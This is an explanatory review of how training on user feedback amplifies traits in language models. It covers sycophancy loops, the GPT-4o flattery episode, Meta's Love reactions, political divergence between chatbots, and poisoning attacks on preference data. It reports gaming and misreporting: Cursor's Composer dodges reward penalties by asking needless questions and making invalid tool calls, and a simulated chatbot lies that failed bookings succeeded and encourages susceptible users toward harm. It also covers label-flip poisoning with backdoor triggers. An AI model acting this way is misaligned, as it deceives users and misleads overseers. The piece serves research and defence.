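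They also derived a correction, which subtracts just enough from the score of responses that agree with the user to keep them from becoming more common. In the example, subtracting 0.20 from the score of every response with a compliment would keep the share of such responses at 20% indefinitely. The correction needs a program that reliably detects agreement, and it covers only the traits a company has thought to look for.

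### Amplifying something that nobody prefers

A trait people don't particularly like can also spread if it accompanies something they do like. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", about half of its responses were good and mentioned AI, and the rest were poor and didn't. They then had GPT-4.1 rank four responses to each of 5,120 prompts by how helpful and harmless they were, and paired the best response with the worst to form a comparison.

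Before training on these comparisons, 19% of the model's responses mentioned AI. After either RLHF or DPO, nearly all of them did.

When two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But in 41% of the training comparisons it judged, only the winner mentioned AI, and in 0.1% only the loser did. The pattern was similar with human judges, at 36% and 1.3%. A comparison records which response won but not why, so the reward model learned to reward the word as well as quality. On new pairs with similar content, the reward model preferred the response that mentioned AI 77% of the time, nearly the reverse of GPT-4.1's preference.

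To test whether the link to quality was responsible, Hahm and colleagues built versions of the model with a weaker link or almost none. With a weak link, choosing the best of 16 responses raised the share that mentioned AI from 11% to 33%. With almost no link, the share didn't rise. They ran this control only with best-of-N sampling, not with RLHF or DPO.

Repeating the cycle eventually reduced the bias. Hahm and colleagues collected new comparisons from the trained model, added them to the old ones and restarted training from the initial model. By the fifth round, the word "AI" spread much more slowly, because both responses in most of the new comparisons contained it, so it could no longer account for which one won. The quality of the responses also improved more slowly. A real preference for compliments would not fade this way, because users would keep favoring the response with a compliment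 whenever only one of the two had it.

The link in this experiment was artificial, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. Strong links may be rare, but a few examples can have an effect. Best-of-N sampling amplified the word "AI" even when only 5% of the comparisons favored a response containing it over one without it and the rest came from an ordinary dataset.

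### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known case in a deployed chatbot started on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

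OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and so had an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the Sunday after the release and began a full rollback the next day.

The ratings are only part of the explanation. The same update changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its account an early assessment. The episode shows how users' ratings can tilt a model, but it covers only one update, so it doesn't show how the tilt grows over many rounds. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

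Even if the thumbs data had been removed from training, users' preferences could still have shaped the model through A/B testing. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* argues that a company that releases an update only if it keeps users coming back is in effect running a training step, because it tries changes and keeps the ones that raise a measured number. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that a version known internally as HH won OpenAI's A/B tests because users returned more often, although the team responsible for the model's tone had warned against it. Daily and weekly return rates had by then become an important measure at the company, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of New York Times reporting.

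Some users had a real and lasting preference for the warmer style. When OpenAI decided to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported protests from users who found its successor cold.

### Meta's Love reactions

Meta ran the closest thing to a controlled experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million messages from the Meta AI chatbot to predict which ones would receive a Love reaction. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight given to this prediction, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

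| Weight on predicted Love | Change in Love reactions | Responses containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Users often give a Love reaction as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. Training on these reactions made the model say goodbye more often. With the highest weight on Love reactions, it sometimes did so turn after turn to a user who was still typing. Both Love-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The mechanism is the same as in the experiment by Hahm and colleagues, except that here nobody planted the link between goodbyes and Love reactions.

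Love reactions are so rare that the 28% increase amounts to only 28 more per 100,000 messages. The average helpfulness score fell by 16% in the same version, and Han and colleagues considered the lower weight a better balance.

The experiment completed only one round of the feedback loop, because the reward model didn't train again on reactions to the new versions. If it had, more goodbyes would have produced more examples of goodbyes with Love reactions, but also many more without them, as users grew tired of a chatbot that kept saying goodbye. The effect on the preference for goodbyes would have depended on whether the reward model learned from the rate of Love reactions or mostly from the messages that received them.

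### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, which makes a code editor, runs the cycle much faster. In March 2026 it described how it trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses to the model's work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. At that pace, twenty rounds take just over four days, although each round probably changes the model far less than in the compliments example.

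Training led Composer to exploit gaps in its rewards. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made to users' code, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A question is often the right response to an unclear request, but the reward didn't penalize asking too many, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. The company noticed the fall in its monitoring and changed the reward.

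An earlier gap involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor had discarded every example with an invalid call, so Composer avoided bad scores by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Both cases show the missing-answer problem. The model wasn't penalised when users didn't answer, so training favoured whatever led them not to answer. The direction of the bias depends on how a company counts missing answers. Meta's thumbs-up model undervalued clarifying questions, while Cursor's reward overvalued them.

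Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in simulated tests, because people who want working code will notice when they don't get it. This is true of broken tool calls but much less true of flattery, because users who are flattered may be the least likely to complain.

### Goblins across model generations

The clearest public example of a habit that grew from one model to the next is ChatGPT's use of metaphors about goblins and similar creatures, though this habit didn't come from users' ratings. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 and rose further with later models.

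ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins came from a reward for a playful style, which OpenAI used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. On most of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward gave higher scores to responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times the rate in other responses.

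The habit then spread to responses without the Nerdy setting, partly because OpenAI trained later models on text its earlier models had written. By the time the company found the cause, it had already begun training GPT-5.5 on data that contained many mentions of goblins. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but the delay shows why feedback loops across model generations are hard to stop, because the next model may have learned a habit before anyone has explained it in the last one.

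### Would choosing the questions help?

These companies all learned from ordinary use or automatic rewards, and none reported using an algorithm to choose which comparisons to ask about. We found no experiment that used a selection rule over repeated rounds of training and compared it with asking random questions. We can therefore only reason about how active learning would affect this process, and there are arguments that it would strengthen the amplification and arguments that it would weaken it.

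One argument for choosing which responses to compare is that only a comparison in which exactly one response has a trait can directly show whether people prefer that trait, as Shapira and colleagues point out. When 20% of responses contain a compliment, 32% of random pairs are mixed, meaning that only one of the two responses contains one. At 93%, only about 13% of pairs are mixed, so random questions become less informative as compliments become the norm. A pipeline that can choose from sixteen responses, like that of Asghari and colleagues, would still find a mixed pair for about two thirds of prompts.

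A good ensemble could also separate a trait from the quality that accompanies it. Suppose one reward model rewards the word "AI" and another rewards the quality of the answer. They agree on most of the comparisons in Hahm and colleagues' data, where the two go together. They disagree when a good answer without the word is paired with a poor answer that contains it, so a disagreement rule would select that pair for labeling. This works only if the language model sometimes generates such a pair and the reward models don't all share the same error.

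The danger comes later, when the reward models agree. Suppose the ensemble learns by round ten that 55% of people prefer compliments, and a disagreement rule stops selecting questions about them. Users then tire of the compliments, and plain responses start to win 55% of the time. The share of compliments would fall from 65% back to 20% by round twenty with up-to-date answers, but would rise to 93% with the old scores.

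Other selection rules would behave differently:

- Uncertainty sampling would keep asking about compliments, as it does about any contested question. Here the extra answers would have a use, because they would give a warning when preferences change.
- Double Thompson sampling compares the responses that reward models rank highest. Once they all favour compliments, both responses will usually contain one, and users will have no chance to reject it.
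- DRTS, the rule that pairs a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one, would tend to put the compliment in the better response. It could create the very link between style and quality that misled the reward model in *Alignment Tampering*.

Choosing questions efficiently can amplify a preference by allowing more rounds of training. If well-chosen questions cut the number of answers needed per round by a factor of ten, a company could run ten rounds with the answers it would otherwise need for one. With a moving reference and β at 1, the share of compliments would be 65% after ten rounds, compared with 23% after one. In the recommender analysis, the more accurate system also reached the extreme sooner.

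Asking some questions at random would help, but a small random sample may contain too few useful pairs. If 93% of responses contain compliments, 500 random comparisons include only about 63 pairs in which just one response has a compliment, and it takes roughly 200 such pairs to tell a 55% preference from a 45% one. A company could instead regularly ask users to compare responses that the model wrote with and without a particular trait. That would have been a good test for flattery in GPT-4o, but few people would have thought to test whether users preferred responses that mention goblins.

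Melikidze and colleagues recommend that anyone who deploys a pipeline like theirs watch for shifts in the data and failures of the reward model. An experiment would show how much monitoring such a pipeline needs. Researchers could give two copies of a model the same simulated users, whose 55% preference for compliments reverses after ten rounds. One copy would learn from randomly chosen comparisons and the other from comparisons on which an ensemble disagrees. The researchers would then count how many rounds each copy takes to stop adding compliments once its users no longer want them.

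## Can a few users change the model for everyone?

The feedback loops in the last section came from honest reactions, but a small group of users could also try to change a model on purpose by rating its answers dishonestly. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a widespread assumption that this risk is minor because the ratings of many ordinary users dilute those of any one person. Hostile users have caused trouble before, as in 2016, when Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because trolls had led it to post offensive tweets (*Large Language Models as Search Engines*, 2025).

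Other users' votes dilute hostile ones well when everyone votes on the same question. If a million users are evenly split between two greetings, 200 hostile votes move the result by 0.01 percentage points. But a chatbot's users ask about many subjects. If only 20 people have rated answers about a small town's water supply, 200 hostile votes make up 91% of the ratings on that subject. A million ratings on unrelated subjects, such as recipes and computer code, do little to offset them.

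### False claims from ordinary ratings

In a paper first posted in July 2025, Hillel and colleagues tested what a user can do with only prompts and ratings. Such a user can't write the training text, but can prompt the model to produce a false statement some of the time and a correct one the rest of the time, and then reward the false one.

The main experiments used Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. Each training set had 2,000 examples, of which 10% were hostile and the rest came from UltraFeedback. The researchers trained mostly with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings instead of comparisons. To find an upper bound, they also simulated an attacker with privileged access who could put false answers directly into the training data. The table shows how often the trained model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

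| Attacker's aim | Attacker's access | Choosing between two answers | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented thing, such as a nonexistent animal | Privileged | 97% | 93% |
| Belief in an invented thing | Ordinary user | 51% to 65% (5% before) | Back to the original answer |
| False financial news | Ordinary user | 81% (34% before) | Back to the original answer |
| Insecure code | Ordinary user | 53% | 60% |

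After the weaker version of the ordinary user's attack, the model picked the false answer 51% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing, so the attack had removed its preference for the truth. The stronger version raised that rate to 65%, partly reversing the preference. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge only fell from 63% before training to around 60%, so a company that checked only general ability would probably miss the change.

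The ordinary user had much less effect when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 training examples, up to 40% of them hostile, the model still gave its original answers about invented things and financial news. When half of 10,000 examples were hostile, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to spread, and Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the model could already write it.

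The false-news results are the strongest evidence that adding ordinary examples does little to dilute hostile ones. With 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of hostile examples and much less on their share. Only examples that reach the training set count, though, so if a company trains on a random 1% of its feedback, a user has to submit about 10,000 hostile ratings to get 100 of them in.

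With DPO, the effect was only 11% in the two-answer test and 5% in open-ended answers. This looks far weaker than the effect with KTO, though Hillel and colleagues call the two comparable. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) suggests a reason. In its experiment, 10% of the comparisons used to train two models favored responses that expressed a negative view of AI. After DPO, both models preferred the negative response in about 99% of those pairs, but the effect on what they wrote was limited. As with likelihood displacement, a model can satisfy DPO's objective without becoming likely to write either response.

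### Where a vote counts most

A hostile vote has more influence where the model has seen little evidence. Suppose people have given ten answers on one subject and 1,000 on another, evenly split in both cases. Ten hostile votes raise the hostile side's share to 75% on the first subject and to 50.5% on the second. The models in an ensemble are also more likely to disagree about the first subject, so a rule that selects questions by disagreement will tend to select questions about it. Active learning may therefore select the questions on which a dishonest answer does the most damage.

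This is an inference, because none of the language model experiments described so far combined a selection rule with hostile labellers. Tests on classifiers support it:

- In *Adversarial Learning* (2017), strict uncertainty sampling picked the attacker's examples in every round of a single trial, and the classifier became less accurate even though every label was correct. A rule with roughly the opposite taste in examples was little affected, but it chose too many examples from one class.
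- In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (2021), researchers hid 500 doctored images among about eight times as many normal ones. The program asked for 500 labels and spent all of them on the doctored images. Its accuracy was 34%, compared with 86% without the attack.
- *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports attacks that succeeded up to 94% of the time when the program selected uncertain examples, a 43% improvement over random selection. The attacker could see the model's parameters.

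In these tests, the attacker planted the examples, which could still be labeled honestly. Chatbot users have a similar opportunity because they write the prompts that a pipeline selects from.

Uncertainty is only part of the explanation. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) looked for the comparisons that would do the most harm under DPO if reversed. They trained a model on clean data and reversed the labels on the pairs it separated most clearly. DPO makes its largest corrections where the model seems confidently wrong, as it does on these reversed pairs. The attack also added a trigger, a fixed phrase meant to switch on harmful answers. By GPT-4's ratings, reversing 0.5% of about 42,500 comparisons this way did roughly as much harm as reversing 4% to 5% at random, though the effect was smaller when measured with a reward model.

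A disagreement rule would seldom select pairs like these, but rules that favour wide gaps would select many. An ordinary user can't inspect a clean copy of the model to find such pairs, and the most damaging pairs for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for two other models.

Without a trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to reverse 25% of the labels to match the effect of reversing 50% at random. They were trying to make the model harmful in general, whereas Hillel and colleagues were promoting a single claim. A few users are therefore much more likely to change what a model says about one obscure subject than to change its general behavior.

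### When 2% of users are easily swayed

A minority of users can also change a model unintentionally. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B with repeated rounds of KTO on ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, users told a chatbot therapist about an urge to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most of these users rated sensible advice highly, but some were written to be gullible or dependent and to reward encouragement to act on the urge.

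Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Ratings from the other 98% did not prevent this, because the model could tell the groups apart and those ratings covered only how it treated the 98%.

An example shows why training leads to this strategy. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and they approve of encouragement 90% of the time and sensible advice 30% of the time. Other users approve of encouragement 10% of the time and sensible advice 80% of the time. Giving everyone sensible advice gets 79.0% approval, and encouraging everyone gets 11.6%. Encouraging only the susceptible users and giving the rest sensible advice gets 80.2%. Training favors this gain of 1.2 percentage points, even though it would be hard to notice in average approval.

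In another scenario, the chatbot's booking tool failed without the user seeing the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded because users gave bad ratings when it admitted the failure. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no increase in either after training on these scenarios.

### From simulated users to deployed chatbots

Later work has found that real users do reward some of this behaviour. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or in which the user handed over personal judgements and decisions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

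In a separate collection of rated conversations, the share of thumbs-ups was higher than average for conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Approval was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, and often regretted it. It stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. They presumably didn't know the belief was false, so ratings are least likely to reveal harm that users don't notice.

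Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses to prompts designed to invite harmful deference. This neither reduced the deference nor made it much worse. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that sycophantic answers increase people's trust in a model, which could lead to more approving ratings, as in the GPT-4o episode.

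These studies show that the incentive simulated by Williams and colleagues exists, but not that a deployed model has learned to single out susceptible people. Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they call one of their other scenarios unrealistic. But harmful behaviour increased in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, not only in the smallest models.

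It is harder to say how the results of Hillel and colleagues would scale. They prompted GPT-5 to produce false statements, and it did so 43% of the time, but they didn't train it on the ratings. They also cite research on other kinds of training data in which the number of hostile examples mattered more than their share, so a larger dataset may offer less protection than it seems to. On the other hand, a company may filter its feedback, mix it with annotators' judgements and use safeguards that outsiders can't test. The experiments establish that 7-billion-parameter models have the weakness, but they don't show how many ratings it would take to change a commercial chatbot.

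### Limits on each account

If the number of hostile examples matters most, a company can limit how many ratings it accepts from each account. With a cap of five ratings per account, 200 hostile examples require 40 accounts instead of one. None of these studies tested such a cap, and anyone who can easily create accounts can evade it.

Removing near-duplicates makes fake accounts less useful, because hostile ratings that promote one claim are likely to come with similar prompts. Meta's pipeline for its AI characters removes them, though Nie and colleagues describe this as a way to reduce redundancy and don't report testing it against attacks.

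*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* deals with a related problem, in which adding near-copies of a response to the data changes the scores that standard RLHF learns. It gives each response a weight based on how similar it is to the others. This guarantees that near-copies can't change the scores much, but it doesn't stop many accounts from voting dishonestly on the same response.

A cap also doesn't remove each person's reason to exaggerate. Someone who finds answers slightly too long may get closer to the length they want by always voting for the shortest. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how standard RLHF can reward such misreporting, and proposes a training method that reduces the incentive without paying people to be honest.

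### Checks before training

Screening is the most direct defence, but it can teach a model to misbehave in ways that pass the screen. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o mini discard conversations in which the chatbot's behaviour looked harmful. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them. Adding standard safety data improved the model's scores on safety tests but removed little of the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training set.

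Other filters look for labels that seem wrong. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) has two reward models check each other's training data, which raised accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark by up to 9.94 points when 40% of the labels were noisy. But deliberate attacks are harder to filter than noise. *PoisonBench* (2024) found that a version of DPO designed for noisy labels was more vulnerable to attack, and *SAFER* (2025) cites research in which reversing 0.3% of labels got past conventional defences.

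Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, don't try to identify hostile labels at all. They remove the comparisons where a reversed label could do the most damage. In a simplified language model that scores responses by a weighted sum of features, reversing a label shifts the training signal by a fixed amount:

impact = β × size of the difference between the two responses' features

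A company can therefore rank its comparisons before training and drop the top K, where K is the largest number of hostile labels it expects. Yang and colleagues proved a limit on how much any K reversed labels can change the model after this step. The company can instead keep these comparisons but give them less weight.

If a company expects up to 200 hostile labels among 2,000, the method discards 200 comparisons even if nobody attacks. It also conflicts with active learning, because optimal experimental design favours comparisons with large feature differences. A company could therefore pay for its most informative answers and then discard them.

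Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, found a compromise. Their algorithm still seeks out uncertain comparisons but trusts the answers less:

weight of an answer = the smaller of 1 and α / uncertainty

With α at 0.2, an answer counts in full if the uncertainty is 0.1 but only 40% if it is 0.5. Di and colleagues measured the total shortfall in quality compared with always showing the best response. After T answers, C of them hostile, the shortfall grows no faster than

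d × √T + d × C

where d is the number of features and the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. They also proved that no method can do much better in the worst case. Hostile answers add little as long as C is no larger than about √T, which is 1,000 for a million answers, or 0.1%. The company has to guess a ceiling for C in advance, though, and the guarantee disappears if the true number is higher. The experiments used synthetic data, so the cost for a real language model is unknown.

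### Trusted raters

A company can also use ratings from users to help choose what to examine, and have trusted people decide what to reward. Meta relies mainly on annotators, partly because it can better control the quality of their data. Seven of the eight models it deployed this way increased use of its AI characters in trials. These results show that a company can improve such a product without making users' ratings its main reward, but they don't show that the product would withstand an attack.

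Asking several raters about each comparison gives more protection. If 5% of raters are hostile and act independently, the chance that at least two out of three are hostile is 0.7%. But collecting three answers per comparison would cancel a threefold reduction in the number of answers needed from active learning, and on matters of taste a majority vote also removes honest minority views. A company could reserve the extra answers for factual claims on subjects with few ratings. It should send those questions to people other than the user who wrote the prompt, or it may ask the attacker again.

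For tasks such as mathematics, a program can check the answer instead, but no program can check whether advice to a grieving person is kind. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that training on rewards from a program's checks uses no outside preference labels, so hostile ratings cannot affect it.

Relying on trusted raters gives more power to whoever assigns their work. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, used people's past judgements to decide who rated which item, without changing any answers. Each person's workload and the number of raters per item stayed the same. In one test on the DICES chatbot conversations, the resulting model flagged 72% of new items as unsafe, compared with 16% when the assignments ignored past judgements. In another test, the share rose only from 0% to 5%.

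In a task about hazards in road videos, they could push the model's scores about 3.5 points up or down on a 100-point scale. Fixing some assignments in advance, by a rule that ignored past judgements, narrowed the gap between the two extremes. A selection rule that matches questions to annotators also decides who judges what, so a company that wants to audit it needs to record those assignments as well as how many answers each person gave.

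## Can feedback from different audiences drive models apart?

People can choose between chatbots, so a company that trains on its own users' answers learns only from the people its chatbot attracts. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) examines where this could lead in politics. Suppose Democrats slightly prefer one chatbot and Republicans another. Training moves each model towards its own audience, and the wider difference gives people more reason to pick the model closer to their views. The researchers call this the centrifugal alignment spiral. It extends the single-model feedback loop described earlier to a setting where users can switch models.

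The spiral can happen only if party affects which model people use, feedback changes a model's answers even to questions people didn't rate, and users notice the resulting differences and act on them. Törnberg and colleagues have evidence for the first two conditions and used a simulation to explore what would happen if all three held.

The idea that feedback from different audiences can drive models apart is older than chatbots. *Competing AI* (2020) simulated four competing programs that each learned from the users who chose them. On a dataset of hand postures, one became best at recognising a fist and another a "stop" sign, although none was designed to specialise.

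### Do Democrats and Republicans choose different models?

The evidence on sorting comes from a companion experiment in which 1,884 Americans judged responses from four AI systems and later chose one to use in a task that paid them for accurate answers. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in the paid one.

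71% of participants returned to a model they had preferred before, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The figures Törnberg and colleagues derived from the experiment imply that about 77% of participants who saw brand names returned, compared with 65% of those who saw neutral labels, so brand loyalty explains only a small part of this tendency. People may also return to a model because it gave them good answers.

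A 20-point gap still leaves each model with a politically mixed audience. If equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans choose between two models, a gap of this size means 60% of each party picks the model on its side, so each model's audience is split 60/40.

Sorting in everyday use may be weaker still. The Pew Research Center survey *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats use chatbots. About 44% of adults use ChatGPT, while one in ten or fewer use Grok or Claude. Roughly nine in ten chatbot users therefore use ChatGPT, so its audience can't lean far towards either party. Sorting looks stronger among people who work in politics. Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use* reports a survey of 68 campaign professionals in which Democrats favoured Claude, Republicans favoured ChatGPT, and almost all Grok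 users were Republicans.

### Training two copies for two audiences

To test the second link, Törnberg and colleagues used OpinionQA, a dataset of multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys that shows how members of each party answered. They took 500 questions on which the parties differed widely and built the feedback in four steps:

1. The model answers each question eight times, choosing one of the listed options each time.
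2. A program creates 50 simulated users per question. For one copy of the model, about 90% of them are Democrats and 10% Republicans. For the other copy, the shares are reversed.
3. Each simulated user prefers the answer that is most popular with their party and rejects the least popular one.
4. DPO trains each copy on its own users' comparisons.

The third step makes the feedback much more one-sided than real feedback would be. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans favour option A over option B. Every simulated Democrat will prefer A and every simulated Republican B, so A wins 90% of the comparisons for one copy and 10% for the other. If the simulated users varied as much as the people in the survey, A would win 57.5% and 37.5%, a gap of 20 points instead of 80.

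The researchers then gave both copies 160 new questions that divide the parties. Averaged over five runs, the copies chose different answers to 40.9% of the questions for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 20.6% for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, and 12.1% for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. In every run, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience chose answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. If the direction were random, all five runs would match the feedback only one time in 32.

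The copies differed much less after weaker training. With one pass through the data instead of two, and a third of the learning rate, they differed on only 3.1% of questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral. Outsiders don't know which setting is closer to what companies do. Törnberg and colleagues didn't train pairs of copies on feedback from the same audience, so some of the larger differences may be due to chance, which makes the consistent direction of the differences better evidence than the percentages.

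### Topics left out of training

The researchers tested whether feedback about one political topic, such as taxes, changes what a model writes about other topics. They divided the political questions into four areas: foreign policy; government, democracy and media; the economy and welfare; and culture, identity and immigration. They removed one area at a time from the training data and tested the two copies on that area alone.

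The Qwen copies still gave different answers to 34% or 40% of the questions, depending on the prompt's wording. They kept between two thirds and more than four fifths of the political gap that appeared when training covered every area. Mistral's shifts were consistent mainly on the economy and welfare. The GPT-OSS copies often differed, but not always in the direction their audiences favored. Feedback on some political subjects can therefore change answers on others, but the effect varies too much between models to predict it for a commercial chatbot. The foreign policy test also had only eight questions.

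In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested milder splits. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on OpinionQA answers, varying one group's share of the examples from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. On questions covered in training, the models' answers were more one-sided than the data. On other questions the shift was smaller, and most of it happened between shares of 30% and 70%. This suggests that a 70/30 audience could change a model's answers to new questions nearly as much as a 90/10 audience.

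### When small differences grow

Törnberg and colleagues then simulated repeated rounds of choice and training, with 5,000 users and four models on a political scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Half of the users are centred on −0.4 and half on 0.4, and the models start close to 0. In each round, users tend to choose a model near their own position, and a number α sets how much nearness matters to them. Each model then moves according to this rule:

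new position = old position + η × (average feedback − old position) − λ × old position

Here η is how quickly a model moves towards its users' average, and λ is the strength of the regularisation that pulls it back to the centre. In the main runs, η is 0.05, λ is 0.01 and α is 4. A model at 0.10 whose users average 0.16 moves out to 0.102. If its users average only 0.11, it moves back to 0.0995.

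A model therefore moves outwards only if its audience is further from the centre than the model is, by a factor of more than 1 + λ/η. For small differences, we can work out from the choice rule that the audience's average is about 0.41 × α times as far out as the model. Differences between models should then grow if

0.41 × α > 1 + λ/η

With the main settings, α has to exceed about 2.9. If η is 0.018, about what the gentler training implies, α has to exceed 3.8. If λ is five times as large, α has to exceed 4.9.

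We can't tell from the human experiment which side of these thresholds real users are on, because nobody measured how far apart the models seemed to participants. If participants in the paid task saw the models as 0.1 apart on the scale, the 19.9-point gap implies an α of about 4, and small differences grow. If they saw them as 0.2 apart, α is about 2 and the differences fade. The main runs use a value near the top of the plausible range. The researchers also tested other values and found plausible cases on both sides of the thresholds.

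When differences between the models grew, those that started slightly to the left or right usually kept their order and moved further apart. The effect was stronger when users tended to return to the same model. Shuffling the feedback among the models before each update largely removed the divergence, which confirms that it came from each model learning from its own audience.

### Would users notice?

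The simulation assumes the third link, that users respond to the differences that feedback produces between models. Törnberg and colleagues didn't test this, but they suggest doing so by asking people to choose between the two trained copies without knowing which is which.

The nearest evidence comes from fact-checking. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) cites preliminary research in which Republican users of X tended to choose Grok over Perplexity, a more neutral chatbot, to check claims. But Grok's politics are well known. A chatbot that drifts with its audience has no such reputation at first, and its users rarely see how it answers anyone else.

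He and colleagues built two fact-checking bots from the same model, giving one left-leaning news sources and instructions and the other right-leaning ones. The bots changed people's trust in headlines even when a bot's politics differed from the user's, so people can learn from a model whose politics they don't share if they use it. Unfortunately, the bots also changed people's trust when the fact-checks were wrong.

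Differences that users notice between models may come from the companies that build them rather than from feedback. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted. Grok's makers set out to build a chatbot that was "not woke", so its appeal to Republicans doesn't show that feedback changed its politics.

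### Pooling the feedback

As a remedy, Törnberg and colleagues tested training each model partly or wholly on feedback from the whole population. They used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and ran each condition once. The middle column below shows the approximate audience each mixture corresponds to, if the pooled feedback represents both parties equally.

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Equivalent audience split | Questions with different answers |
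|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90/10 | 31.9% |
| 25% | 80/20 | 21.3% |
| 50% | 70/30 | 16.9% |
| 75% | 60/40 | 10.0% |
| 100% | 50/50 | 3.8% |

With full pooling, the two copies learned from different random samples of the same population, so the remaining 3.8% is a rough estimate of how much they differ by chance. The 60/40 row is closest to the sorting in the paid task, and its figure is less than a third of the figure for separate audiences.

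A second experiment shows roughly how much single runs vary. It kept the audiences at 90/10 and increased the number of simulated users per question from 10 to 20 to 50, which raised the divergence from 20.6% to 26.9% to 32.9%. The run with 20 users differed from the first row of the table only in its random seed, yet the results are five points apart. This gap is larger than the change from 25% to 50% pooling but far smaller than the overall fall of 28 points, so the main result is probably real for this model.

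Pooling feedback from different audiences may work only if a company does it early. When Liu, Xu and colleagues used DPO to train a model on a balanced dataset after it had already learned to favour one party, the model stayed close to its earlier position. It moved back only when a clear majority of the examples came from the other side. Training the model to imitate a balanced set of answers did restore the balance.

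A company can also pool only the feedback it has. Törnberg and colleagues suggest that competitors could share reference datasets, evaluation standards or independent audits without exchanging raw user data. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) proposes training a model partly on its competitors' answers. In its experiments, this helped models that had become too specialised to serve other users well. A model trained this way may also pick up its competitors' political leanings. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that models inherited such leanings from a teacher model even when the training text contained no explicit opinion questions.

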